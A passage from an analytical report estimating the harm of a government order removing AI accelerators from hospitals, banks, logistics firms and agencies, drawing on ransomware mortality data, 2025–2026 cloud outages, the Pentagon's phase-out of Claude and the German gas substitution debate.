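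Removing an AI tool would sometimes do no harm. Epic's sepsis model was in use at hundreds of American hospitals before an outside evaluation of 38,455 hospitalizations found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. The hospitals using it had not noticed how poor it was, so hospitals advising an official on what to remove may overestimate or underestimate how much they depend on a tool.

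### Time to harm

*Time to harm* is the time from when a tool stops until the first patient is worse off. The times below are rough judgments for a hospital that still has the staff to use the fallback.

| Hospital AI | Time to harm | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke alerts and emergency scans | Minutes | A specialist reads the scan unprompted |
| Alerts for sepsis and deterioration | Hours | Nurses' rounds and an older warning score |
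| Note-taking | Days | Doctors type |
| Reading of screening scans | Weeks | More readers, or one reading instead of two |
| Billing | Weeks | Clerks, or late claims |

Stroke tools rank highest because brain tissue dies while a clot blocks an artery. *Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Digital Technologies Across the Stroke Continuum* describes them as routine in many stroke centers. Sánchez reports a randomized trial at four centers in which automatic alerts led to clot removal starting about 11 minutes earlier. *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* reports that the median time from scan to the start of the procedure fell from 47 to 35 minutes after a large Swedish hospital introduced its tool. *CATalyze-AI* covers two smaller hospitals that refer patients elsewhere. It reports no clear change in its main measure, the time from arrival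 to a transfer request, though some later steps became faster.

Removing a stroke tool would therefore delay care by about ten minutes per patient at a hospital where specialists are still watching for strokes. None of these studies covers a hospital where specialists have stopped watching at night. The delay there could last hours, and an official who relied on the published trials would badly underestimate it.

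The evidence on deterioration alerts, which warn that a patient on an ordinary ward is getting worse, is weaker. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* found that, among patients who triggered an alert, 1.06% went into cardiac arrest if staff reassessed or treated them within 24 hours, compared with 2.07% of the others. But the others may have included patients whose hearts stopped before anyone could respond, which would exaggerate the benefit. *The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems*, a review, lists 12 studies that measured mortality. Five found better survival and seven found no significant change. For sepsis, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* includes two trials in which patients got antibiotics sooner, by about 40 minutes in one and 4 minutes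 in the other.

Without these alerts, hospitals would fall back on older warning scores, which are also poor. The scores raise many false alarms and still miss deteriorating patients, according to *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. But an order to take accelerators might not affect alerts that run on ordinary processors.

*From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* lists documentation and billing among the repetitive tasks suitable for AI. A doctor who loses a note-taking program types the notes after the shift, and it may take several days before the doctor's tiredness or shorter patient list hurts anyone. Losing AI for billing does no medical harm until the hospital runs short of money, which could happen because most hospital profit margins are in the low single digits, according to McGlave and colleagues.

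*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) follows a fictional nurse, a composite of real nurses' experiences, who deals with at least eight kinds of AI in one shift. One of them schedules the staff, and she spends a week failing to find anyone who can override it. Losing that tool might leave a ward at her hospital short of nurses by the next shift, even though scheduling sounds like office work that could wait for weeks. The nurse is also part of the fallback for several of the other tools, including the ones that write chart summaries and explain discharge instructions. She could probably cover for any one of them, but if an order stopped all eight, she would have to cover for them at the same time.

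### Why the ransomware figures are an upper bound

Ransomware at its worst stops the records, the imaging network and the laboratory system, along with any AI that needs their data. An order that took only accelerators would stop only the AI, so it should do less harm to the same hospital over the same period. The operator could also give some warning, which ransomware attackers do not, and the hospital would not have to rebuild its systems afterwards. An accelerator order would therefore raise deaths among patients already in a hospital by at most 34 to 38%, and probably by far less.

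The ransomware figures would apply almost directly to a hospital if the government took the entire data center that held its records. They would also apply if AI agents had come to route laboratory results or enter orders and nobody remembered how to do those tasks by hand.

Another problem with the data is that the attacks took place between 2016 and 2021, when hospitals had little of today's AI and still had the staff to work without it. A hospital that has since cut its night radiologists might lose more patients if its AI accelerators were taken than a 2019 hospital lost in a mild ransomware attack. Attacked hospitals also returned to normal patient volume in three weeks, whereas an emergency might keep the chips away for months, long enough for slower harms to appear.

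### From a percentage to deaths

Converting a relative rise in mortality into a number of deaths requires a baseline mortality rate and the number of patients. The calculation below does this for an average hospital in the ransomware study.

1. The baseline risk of dying in hospital is 3.74%. A rise of 34% adds 1.27 percentage points.
2. The average attacked hospital had 3,334 Medicare admissions in 2019, or 9.1 a day. Assume that each patient stays five days. About 46 Medicare patients are then in the hospital at any moment.
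3. Multiplying 46 patients by 1.27% gives 0.58 extra deaths.

The five-day stay is an assumption, and the other inputs come from Neprash and colleagues. Patients in bed on a given day face a risk higher than 3.74%, but the researchers estimated the 1.27-point rise for exactly these patients, so that rise is safer to use than the percentage.

The method gives 57 deaths when applied to the working paper's smaller rise of 0.77 points and its 163 attacked hospitals. That is within the researchers' own estimate of 42 to 67 Medicare patients killed between 2016 and 2021, which Paubox, an email security company, reports from an earlier version of the research.

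For 100 such hospitals, the published estimate implies 58 deaths, with a range of about 19 to 97 from statistical uncertainty alone. That excludes everyone whom traditional Medicare does not cover, as well as patients who arrive after the systems have failed. McGlave and colleagues found that the death rate rose by 0.43 to 0.54 percentage points among patients admitted during the first week, which would add roughly 25 deaths per 100 hospitals. This second estimate is less reliable because hospitals under attack choose whom to admit.

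The 58 deaths are from hospitals losing nearly all their systems. To estimate the deaths from an order that removes only AI accelerators, a planner has to multiply that figure by the share of the harm that comes from losing the AI alone. A share of a tenth would give about 6 deaths, and a share of half would give 29. No study gives the share, and it must differ between a hospital that uses AI to draft letters and one that uses it to decide which scans a doctor sees that night.

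## What happens when banks, logistics firms and governments lose computing capacity

Outside hospitals, the first people to suffer from lost computing capacity are usually waiting for a payment, a parcel or a decision. Nobody has measured their losses as carefully as Neprash and colleagues measured hospital deaths, so planners have to rely on company statements and news reports about recent events. Most of those events were accidents or attacks that stopped ordinary servers. In one case, the American government ordered its own agencies to stop using one AI model, which is the closest anyone has come to forcing critical services to give up AI.

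### The strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

In early March 2026, Iranian drones or missiles hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one in Bahrain, all belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's largest cloud company. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports outages in banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. Four large UAE lenders had interruptions, according to *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (The National, 2026).

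One of them, Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, said its mobile app and call center were down for about 48 hours, while its branches, cash machines, cards, website and corporate banking kept working (ADCB, 2026). During the outage the bank directed customers to its website and WhatsApp, and those making domestic transfers could also use a separate payments app, according to The National's *Phone banking and digital apps of some UAE banks disrupted* (2026). Payments therefore continued, but customers often phone the bank when its app fails, and the phone line had failed at the same time, presumably from the same cause.

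It would have been hard for the channels that still worked to replace the app for long. About 93% of the bank's customers, or 1.9 million people, had registered for digital banking, according to The National's *Banks can’t afford to fall behind on AI* (2026). In the summer, an unrelated technical fault disrupted the same app on and off for a week, which was longer than the disruption from the strikes.

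Several other companies recovered sooner. The ride-hailing company Careem was fully operational by March 3, according to Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE*. EnterpriseAM, a business news service, reported that Careem, the food delivery company Talabat and three financial firms were working again while ADCB's app was still down. Affected services were recovering by moving to Amazon facilities in Europe, the United States and Asia. EnterpriseAM also moved its own website and restored missing data by hand from local copies.

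Moving services to another region did not always go smoothly. Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026), a software supplier's incident log, records that engineers moved all services but found on March 5 that some network addresses still pointed to the failed region. The disruption to an AI security product lasted much longer, and its log, Cisco's *Service outage in UAE region* (2026), still recorded no change on March 12.

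Many companies had prepared for the loss of one building but not two. Amazon divides each region into *availability zones*, separate groups of data centers meant to fail independently. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE, so standard backup plans failed, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. A company that had chosen two of the three zones at random for its work had a one in three chance of losing both.

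The harm depended far more on how quickly a company could move its systems to another region than on how quickly Amazon could rebuild. Amazon first estimated that restoring power and connections would take at least a day, but by April 30 it expected to need several months (Arab News, *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*, 2026). In September it said that it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was still effectively offline. Most customers had by then set up again in other regions (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). ADCB's customers lost their app for two days, while Amazon's buildings stayed out of use for more than six months.

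A government that took the same capacity would leave customers' data intact and could let them copy it out first. But those customers might have more trouble finding replacement capacity than the Gulf companies did. The Gulf companies were mostly moving ordinary server work out of a small part of Amazon's worldwide network, and the rest was running normally. A national order for accelerators would remove a larger share of a scarcer resource. Haranas quotes the head of an Amazon partner company as saying that people do not realize how scarce AI inference capacity already is.

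The law can also make a move difficult. The newsletter Outage Roundup (2026) reports that some customers found it hard to follow Amazon's advice to leave because they must keep their data in a particular country. Regulators could waive such rules in an emergency, but a bank would want the waiver in writing before sending customer records abroad.

Amazon's civilian customers also shared a cloud provider with the US military, which ran some intelligence work on AWS. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting American forces. If a government moved its defensive AI into a commercial data center during a war, the banks and hospitals still using that building could likewise be exposed to attack.

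### The Amazon failure of October 2025

The failure that began at Amazon late on October 19, 2025, Pacific time, lasted about 14 and a half hours and destroyed nothing. It started with the list of network addresses that lets other programs find DynamoDB, a widely used database service. According to Amazon Web Services' *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, several copies of one program keep that list up to date. One copy ran unusually late and replaced a new list with an old one. Another copy was deleting outdated lists at the time and deleted the one that had just gone into use. Programs could then find no address for the database in Northern Virginia.

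Engineers restored the addresses in a little over two and a half hours, but the disruption continued for almost 12 more hours. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost contact with many of them and tried to reconnect to them all at once. The attempts timed out before finishing, new attempts joined the queue, and the system stopped making progress. Amazon had no established procedure for this. Its engineers eventually limited incoming requests and restarted parts of the system.

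Virtual servers that were already running kept working throughout, but customers who tried to start new ones got errors, including one for insufficient capacity. An eviction would instead stop running workloads. The evicted customers would then all try to start servers elsewhere, and could get the same errors even where machines were idle, because a cloud company can assign only a limited number at a time. An operator clearing its chips could reduce this risk by evicting customers in batches.

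Amazon's automatic fallbacks made part of the problem worse. They test whether equipment is healthy and send traffic elsewhere if it is not. Some new servers failed these tests only because their network settings had not arrived yet, so the fallbacks took working equipment out of service. Engineers had to turn off the automatic switching.

When one of Amazon's services ran short of capacity, engineers held back background jobs to let live requests through. They could apply this rule quickly because they could see the type of each request without knowing who had sent it. But the rule would put a live request from a video game ahead of a hospital's overnight batch of scans.

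During the outage, customers reported problems at the British banks Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland, according to The Independent. Murray (2025), the responsible minister, told Parliament in *Amazon Web Services* that the outage had affected the Home Office, the vehicle licensing agency, the benefits department and the tax authority, and that the cost was not yet known. Amazon's own deliveries ran late. One warehouse had no useful fallback for one shift. A worker there spent ten hours on standby in case the system came back, according to an online post quoted by GeekWire.

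### Three separate faults in November 2026

Within five days in November 2026, failures with different causes hit Microsoft, American air traffic control and the country's largest bank. Goldstein (2026) notes in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* that, according to the organizations themselves, none was an attack.

On Thursday, November 12, Microsoft's email, its Teams meeting software and its AI assistant Copilot failed for users around the world. Microsoft traced the problem partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer, according to the Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). This was the only one of the three failures known to have stopped an AI service. It is weak evidence about dependence on AI, though, because offices that lost Copilot also lost their email.

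On Friday the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all departures in the country for between four and five hours. A newly installed router had overwhelmed its network, according to Richardson (2026), in *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure*. Communications failed at 17 control centers. The fallback was to keep aircraft on the ground, which protected passengers but disrupted their travel. The agency counted about 12,462 cancellations that day, not all because of the stop, according to EconoTimes' *FAA Network Instability Disrupts 17 Centers, Prompts Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). Richardson puts the figure at nearly 20,000. The disruption continued over the weekend, many times longer than the fault lasted.

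One Monday, a software bug in a system on JPMorgan Chase's own premises slowed the bank's transactions. Bussewitz and Sweet (2026) report in *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* that customers of other banks noticed delays when sending money to Chase or receiving it from Chase, although their own banks' systems were working. Zelle, a money transfer service owned by several large banks, was also fully operational, but some of its payments were late. Normal processing resumed that evening, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Says Software Fault No Longer Delays Transactions* (2026). A bank that lost its AI fraud checks could delay other banks' payments in the same way, which is a reason to count those banks' customers as well as its own when judging its importance.

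These failures resemble an eviction only weakly, because nobody took capacity away and engineers could fix the cause within hours. They are more useful as a warning about the defense itself. The Associated Press reports that AI tools are finding software flaws faster than before and that companies are hurrying to repair them, which can cause new faults. According to Goldstein, Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 vulnerabilities in November alone. If a government redirected accelerators to finding flaws, banks and airports would have to install many more repairs under pressure. Some installations would fail, and planners should subtract that harm from the expected benefit of the defense.

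### The removal of Claude from the American government

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, refused to drop contract terms that barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. During the dispute, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude on the government's terms, but then ordered Claude's removal instead.

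On February 27, 2026, President Trump told all federal agencies to "immediately cease all use" of Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase out existing uses, according to *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*, a summary by the law firm Taft. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk the same day and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with it, effective immediately. The formal designation followed on March 5. By then Claude was already widely embedded in military and national security systems, according to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

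A Pentagon memo of March 6 allowed exceptions to the six-month ramp-down of Anthropic use "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", for mission-critical activities that directly supported national security operations and had no viable alternative (Reuters, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*, 2026). A unit that wanted an exemption had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. Six months gives officials time to examine such plans one at a time, which they would not have if they needed chips the same evening.

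Installing another model on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on the old one takes much longer, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. People familiar with the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic expected the military to need three months or more to regain a comparably powerful tool on its classified networks, according to *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools*. Operators would have to rearrange the data they feed into the model, reconsider how they share data with intelligence agencies, and check that the new model behaved as the military expected. These forecasts date from the first weeks of the dispute, and the actual replacement time may have been different.

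The choice of replacements was also narrow. Elon Musk's company xAI had an agreement to provide its model Grok on classified systems, but Grok might not have been an equal substitute. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT were then available only on unclassified systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*. An agency that needed a replacement on classified systems might therefore have had only Grok.

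The Pentagon lost a model but kept its access to chips, so it could run another model in Claude's place. A customer evicted from its accelerators would lose the chips, but could keep using the same model if another data center had room, and would avoid most of the retraining and checking. If only a different AI company had room, the customer would also have to change models and do much of the work that the Pentagon faced. The two days that ADCB needed are therefore a better guide for customers that can move the same software, and the months forecast for the Pentagon for those that have to change models. A bank may have fewer secret networks than the Pentagon, but it also has to test a new model before trusting it with payments.

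In August a federal court in California found that a designation parallel to the Pentagon's, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by 2 to 1, accepting the argument that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

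The appeals court ruled four weeks after the six-month phase-out was due to end. A judge can suspend an order much sooner, but a company that lost its chips for a few weeks would probably get them back before any court decided whether the government had the right to take them.

### What fails first without AI

In the accidents above, AI mostly either didn't stop or stopped along with everything else, so they show little about what an order covering only accelerators would do. To estimate that, a planner has to look at what AI does in each sector and work out what would happen in the first hour without it. The figures in the examples below are invented.

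A bank that falls back on its older fraud rules has to choose how strict to make them. Suppose it handles a million card payments a day, including 1,000 fraudulent ones averaging $200 each. With AI, it stops 80% of the fraud and wrongly blocks 0.2% of honest payments, or about 2,000 a day. The bank could run the older rules at either of two settings.

| Setting | Fraudulent payments missed per day | Honest payments blocked per day |
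|---|---|---|
| With AI | 200 | 2,000 |
| Older rules, strict | 200 | 20,000 |
| Older rules, lenient | 500 | 2,000 |

The lenient setting lets through 300 more fraudulent payments than the strict one, at a cost of $60,000 a day, but avoids wrongly blocking 18,000 honest customers. It is the better choice if wrongly blocking a payment does more than $3.33 of harm. But criminals would soon notice the weaker checks. If they made five times as many attempts, the lenient setting would cost $300,000 a day more than the strict one, and the break-even point would rise to $16.67.

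A bank might still choose strict rules more often than is good for the public, since it usually pays for much of the fraud while its customers bear most of the harm when it refuses a payment. Regulators could ask banks to be lenient with payments for groceries and medicine and strict with payments for goods that thieves can easily resell. Card networks can also approve payments on behalf of a bank whose systems do not respond. This fallback would be weaker if the network's own checks ran on accelerators that the government had taken.

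Delivery companies can often keep working for a while from the last plan they made. When an Amazon outage interrupted deliveries in December 2021, some drivers who already had routes put their phones in airplane mode, stayed logged in and kept delivering, while those without routes had no work, according to Fortune (2021). A company that assigns routes each morning could therefore lose its planning program at noon and still finish most of the day's deliveries. The harm would come the next morning, when it needed new routes. Ride-hailing and food delivery companies have no plan to fall back on, because they match each order to a driver as it comes in.

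Warehouses stop sooner when they lose computing capacity, because workers need to be told which shelf to visit next. Those instructions usually come from a stock database on an ordinary server, though, and many routing programs also run without accelerators. An order to take accelerators would more likely affect newer tools, such as robots that recognize objects by camera and agents that reschedule late trucks. The first sign of trouble might be a pile of unusual parcels that the robots normally sort.

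In a benefits office, no claimant is harmed in the first hour, and the damage comes from the backlog. Suppose that *a* claims arrive each day, staff can decide *m* without AI and *c* with it, and the AI is gone for *T* days. The time needed to clear the backlog after the AI returns is

*T* × (*a* − *m*) / (*c* − *a*).

If 10,000 claims arrive each day and the office can decide 6,000 without AI and 11,000 with it, losing AI for ten days leaves 40,000 claims undecided. Once AI is back, the office needs another 40 days to catch up. If an office has little spare capacity, claimants can face hardship long after the government has returned the chips. The office can shorten the delay by paying claimants provisionally and checking later, though some payments will be mistaken.

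Asked about internet failure, British ministers said the tax authority runs most of its core systems over private links and would keep them running, with manual processes and other channels for some public services, according to PublicTechnology. The benefits department also has plans to offer support by other means. But a private link does not help if the computer at the other end has lost its accelerators, and the government hosts up to 60% of its systems on cloud platforms. A fallback also has to survive the event that disables the main system. In 2025, for example, a data center fire in South Korea took hundreds of government services offline.

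Emergency call centers have the least time to adjust. A center may use AI to answer routine inquiries, translate or write down what callers say, while people handle the emergencies. Suppose ten call-takers can answer 120 calls an hour between them. Each hour they receive 90 emergency calls, and an AI system answers 50 routine ones. If the AI stops, the call-takers face 140 calls an hour, and the queue grows by 20 an hour. They can answer the emergency line first, but some people who get no answer on the routine line will dial the emergency number. A recorded message telling routine callers to try again tomorrow might protect more lives than trying to keep the whole service going.

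The harm is much greater if the system that connects the calls also fails. During the October 2025 outage, people who phoned businesses through Amazon's call center service heard busy tones, error messages or silence, and some staff could not sign in. An order limited to accelerators should not affect basic call routing unless the center uses a voice model to answer every call.

### Notice, duration and spare capacity

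The events differ most in how much warning people had and whether the work could go somewhere else.

| Event | Notice | Length of the loss | Where the work could go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf strikes | None | Two days for ADCB's app, over six months for the buildings | Other Amazon regions |
| Amazon failure | None | About 14.5 hours | Copies in other regions, for customers that had them |
| FAA failure | None | Four to five hours | Nowhere, so flights waited |
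| JPMorgan fault | None | Less than a day | Nowhere, so some payments were late |
| Removal of Claude | Six months for agencies | Indefinite | Other companies' models |

A short warning helps some services more than others. With an hour, a bank could load its older fraud rules and an emergency call center could call in extra staff. With a day, a delivery company could plan several days of routes and an agency could run its waiting claims through the model before losing it. Most organizations would need at least weeks to test and adopt a different model. A government that can wait an hour should therefore probably do so, unless the attack would do more damage in that hour than the warning would prevent. Longer notice brings smaller gains for most live services and may also reveal the defenders' plans to an attacker.

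Which services matter most depends on how long the loss lasts. In the first hour, the greatest worry is emergency calls and card payments. After a day it is deliveries, and after two weeks it may be benefits. By then the bank may have tuned its older rules and hired people to review suspicious payments. None of the accidents tested such fallbacks for months, because engineers repaired the fault or customers moved. An order of uncertain length would leave managers unsure whether to wait or pay for a replacement. The government could help by naming a date on which it would either return the chips or renew the order.

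Spare capacity is the difference that most limits what can be learned from the Gulf recovery. Suppose a country has 100 units of accelerator capacity, of which 90 are in use. If the government takes ten units, every workload can continue, because either the government uses the idle units or the customers it evicts move to them. If it takes 30, there is no room inside the country for 20 units of work. Careem was back within days because there was spare capacity for its work.

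## Adding up the harm across an economy

Adding up the separate losses of the banks, delivery companies and benefits offices that lose their AI gives the wrong national total. The sum counts some losses twice, because a shop that cannot take payments also buys less from its suppliers. It also leaves out gains elsewhere that partly offset the losses, as when a customer whose delivery app is down orders from a rival. Economists avoid both errors by starting with what the whole economy spends on an input and working out how far output falls when some of that input is lost.

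### From a share of spending to a loss of output

The simplest method uses a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When an economy loses a small part of an input, national output falls by the proportional loss multiplied by the input's share of total spending. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) gives the example of a technology that accounts for 20% of all spending. If it becomes 10% less productive, output falls by 2%.

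The theorem works because companies keep buying an input until the last unit is worth about what they pay for it. The price therefore reflects what they would lose without that unit. This includes the effect on their customers, since what a company will pay for an input depends on what it can sell. The result holds after everyone has had time to adjust. If another producer makes exactly the same thing, the result is only an upper bound on the loss, as when one cloud company loses chips while its rivals have identical chips to spare.

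Suppose that accelerators account for 1% of a country's spending and the government removes 30% of them. Hulten's theorem implies that output would fall by 0.3%. This estimate is probably too low, because the theorem gives only the rate of harm when the first accelerators are removed. Once the least valuable uses have gone, each further accelerator is worth more than its old price.

In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019), Baqaee and Farhi extended the theorem to large losses. Their correction matters most for inputs that are hard to replace. It almost tripled their estimate of the effect of the 1970s oil shocks on world output.

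A shortcut based on their work uses the average of the input's spending share before and after the loss. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, apply it to a 30% fall in German gas imports, assuming that scarcity raises gas's share of national spending from 1.2% to 4.8%. Multiplying the average share, 3%, by 0.357 (the absolute value of ln 0.7) gives a loss of about 1%, compared with 0.4% using the starting share alone. A planner cannot know the later share in advance, but could remove a little capacity first, watch accelerator rental prices, and reconsider if total spending on accelerators rose faster than expected.

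### A worked example

To forecast the loss from removing capacity, the planner needs the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily users can replace one input with others. If it is 0.2, a 10% rise in the relative price of accelerators leads companies to use about 2% fewer of them relative to other inputs. If it is zero, companies must use inputs in fixed proportions, and nothing can replace a missing one.

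A constant-elasticity production function turns this number into a loss of output. Let *α* be the input's share of spending, *x* the share of the input removed and *σ* the elasticity, and write *k* = (1 − *σ*)/*σ*. If the supply of every other input stays the same, output as a fraction of its old level is

[*α*(1 − *x*)^(−*k*) + 1 − *α*]^(−1/*k*).

For *α* = 0.01, *x* = 0.3 and *σ* = 0.2, the steps are as follows.

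1. *k* = 0.8/0.2 = 4.
2. 0.7^(−4) = 4.165.
3. 0.01 × 4.165 + 0.99 = 1.0316.
4. 1.0316^(−1/4) = 0.992, a loss of about 0.8%.

With an elasticity of 0.05, *k* is 19. Then 0.7^(−19) is 877, and the sum in the third step is 9.76. Output falls to 9.76^(−1/19) = 0.887 of its old level, a loss of about 11%. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes (1 − *x*)^*α*, and the loss is 0.36%.

| Elasticity | Loss with 10% removed | With 20% removed | With 30% removed |
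|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| 0.2 | 0.13% | 0.36% | 0.78% |
| 0.05 | 0.33% | 2.7% | 11.3% |
| 0 | 10% | 20% | 30% |

Each row is a harm curve measured in output. At an elasticity of 0.05, removing the first tenth of the capacity reduces output by a third of a percent, and removing the third tenth reduces it by more than 8 percentage points. A planner who extrapolated from the first removal would badly underestimate the harm of later ones. Moll and colleagues calculate that, at this elasticity, doubling the spending share to 2% raises the loss caused by a 20% cut from 2.7% to 4.5%, so the same order would do more harm as AI's share of the economy grew.

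The losses in the table last only as long as the shortage. If output is 11% lower for one week, the country loses about 0.2% of a year's output.

One can check such a forecast by working out the spending it implies. With 30% removed, the accelerators' share of spending would rise from 1% to 4% with an elasticity of 0.2, and to 90% with an elasticity of 0.05. No country would spend that much of its income on accelerators, because people would find another way of working long before then. The 11% figure could therefore apply only before they had time to find one.

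### The elasticity nobody has measured

Nobody has measured how easily an economy can replace AI capacity with other inputs. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a model of labor markets in developing countries, depends on a closely related number, the elasticity of substitution between AI and workers. It cites a US estimate of 0.5 to 0.7 but notes that this is for ordinary capital, not AI. With an elasticity of 0.5, the loss in the example would be about 0.4%.

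*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily AI companies can substitute between computing capacity and their researchers' labor. The result depends almost entirely on how capacity is defined. The elasticity of substitution is 2.58, which makes the two easy to exchange, if capacity means all research computing, but about zero if it means the number of experiments a company can run at the scale of the largest models. Neither estimate covers hospitals or banks.

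Customers' response to prices is the nearest thing anyone has measured outside the AI companies. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) gives preliminary estimates of just above one for the short-run price elasticity of demand for language models, which means that a 10% price rise cuts use by slightly more than 10%. If that held for all accelerators after an order, removing 30% of them would lower output by only about 0.36%, the figure in the table for an elasticity of 1. But customers who face a higher price for one model may buy another, which they could not do if every provider had lost chips.

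An average elasticity may also hide the users who matter most. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on the model marketplace OpenRouter, describes overall demand as inelastic, which differs somewhat from what Demirer and colleagues found. Businesses with mission-critical tasks pay high prices, while hobbyists move to cheaper models. If a government removed the hobbyists' workloads first, the elasticity would be fairly high at the start of the harm curve and fall as removals reached the businesses. Taking 30% of everyone's capacity would instead affect the businesses immediately.

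Moll and colleagues point out that substitution is easier for a whole economy than for a single production process, because customers can switch to other products and suppliers. Substitution also gets easier with time. A glassmaker cannot convert a furnace from gas to oil overnight, but one in Germany did it when given long enough. For AI, an elasticity of substitution near zero therefore seems plausible in the first hours and a much higher one after several months, though these are guesses.

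### The German gas debate

In 2022 German economists used this method to forecast the effects of losing a small but important input, which the country later lost. Germany was getting 55% of its gas from Russia when Russia invaded Ukraine in February. On March 7, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues forecast in *What if?* that ending Russian energy imports would lower German output by between 0.5% and 3% in the short run. Their highest calculated figure was 2.3%, which they rounded up to 3% to allow for effects they had left out.

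The warnings from industry were much worse. The head of the chemicals company BASF said a cut-off could cause Germany's worst crisis since the Second World War. The director of an industry-funded institute warned of 2.5 or 3 million more unemployed. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on such mathematical models, and Germany kept importing. Moll and colleagues stress that unions or business associations had paid for several of the gloomy forecasts, which ranged from 6% to 12%. But *Can Price Controls Be Optimal?* (Krebs and Weber, 2024) also lists worst-case losses from bodies without that interest: 9% from Germany's central bank and 8 to 10% from its main economic research institutes.

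Russia then cut off the gas itself, in stages from June to the end of August 2022. Between July 2022 and March 2023, Germany used 20% less gas than in the same months of earlier years, and industry used 26% less. If industry needed a fixed amount of gas for each unit of output, its output should have fallen by about 26%, but it hardly fell. Energy-intensive industries such as chemicals produced almost 20% less, but their customers imported what they needed. BASF made less ammonia in Germany and more at its plants abroad. National output shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter of 2022 and then stagnated. Hassan (2023) notes in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution* that within a month of its public warning, BASF told investors that it could halve its gas use without disaster.

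Gas rose from about 1% of national spending to about 4%, close to what the forecasters had assumed. In the production function above, a 20% cut in gas and that rise in its share of spending imply an elasticity of 0.14. This figure is rough because 4% was a brief peak and prices depended on the whole European market.

The retrospective is not an independent check, because Moll helped to write the original forecast. The main criticism of it, by Krebs and Weber, is not independent either, because Krebs had forecast a loss of 5 to 12%. They argue that output should be compared with what it would have been without the crisis, not with its earlier level. Output over the following year was 4.1% below the research institutes' forecast of spring 2022. They also argue that the sudden stop in the original forecast never happened. Germany went on buying Russian gas into the summer and paid whatever it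 took to get gas elsewhere, so net imports in 2022 were 0.7% higher than in 2021.

Moll and colleagues reply to the second point with a calculation. Germany ended the winter with about 160 terawatt-hours of gas in storage and had received about 100 from Russia since April. If Russian gas had stopped on April 1, storage would still have been 25% full at the end of the winter. The gas would therefore probably have lasted, but the calculation doesn't show what companies would have paid for it.

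The critics are right that output must be compared with a forecast, but besides the effect of losing gas, their 4.1% includes the effects of higher prices for other energy, the central bank's interest rate rises, and any error in a forecast that expected a strong recovery from the pandemic. Krebs and Weber estimate that more expensive energy imports directly cost Germany about 2% of national income, and that lower spending and production roughly doubled the loss.

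The production function leaves out this doubling. Hamilton (2023), in *Discussion of “The Power of Substitution”*, points out that the function holds employment and the use of machinery fixed, although a fall in both defines a recession. Moll and colleagues agree that leaving out the effects on consumer spending was probably the largest gap in the original work. A planner could treat the formula's result as the loss before anyone is laid off, and consider doubling it for a removal that lasts many months.

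The German case is good evidence that losing part of a small input need not bring down everything built on it, but it is weaker evidence about an order for accelerators. German companies had months of warning, full storage tanks and foreign suppliers. Unused accelerator-hours cannot be stored, although a company with notice can run some of its work early. Data centers abroad could replace part of the loss, perhaps within days, if the law allowed the data to leave. Much of the German loss was also money paid to foreign gas suppliers, which an order for domestic chips would not cause.

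Hassan adds that such forecasts assume people can still judge from prices where to save. In Germany they could, and the regulator never had to apply the rationing criteria it had prepared. After an order to hand over accelerators, customers with fixed-price contracts might pay the same price as before and so have no reason to use less computing.

### A value for a lost accelerator-hour

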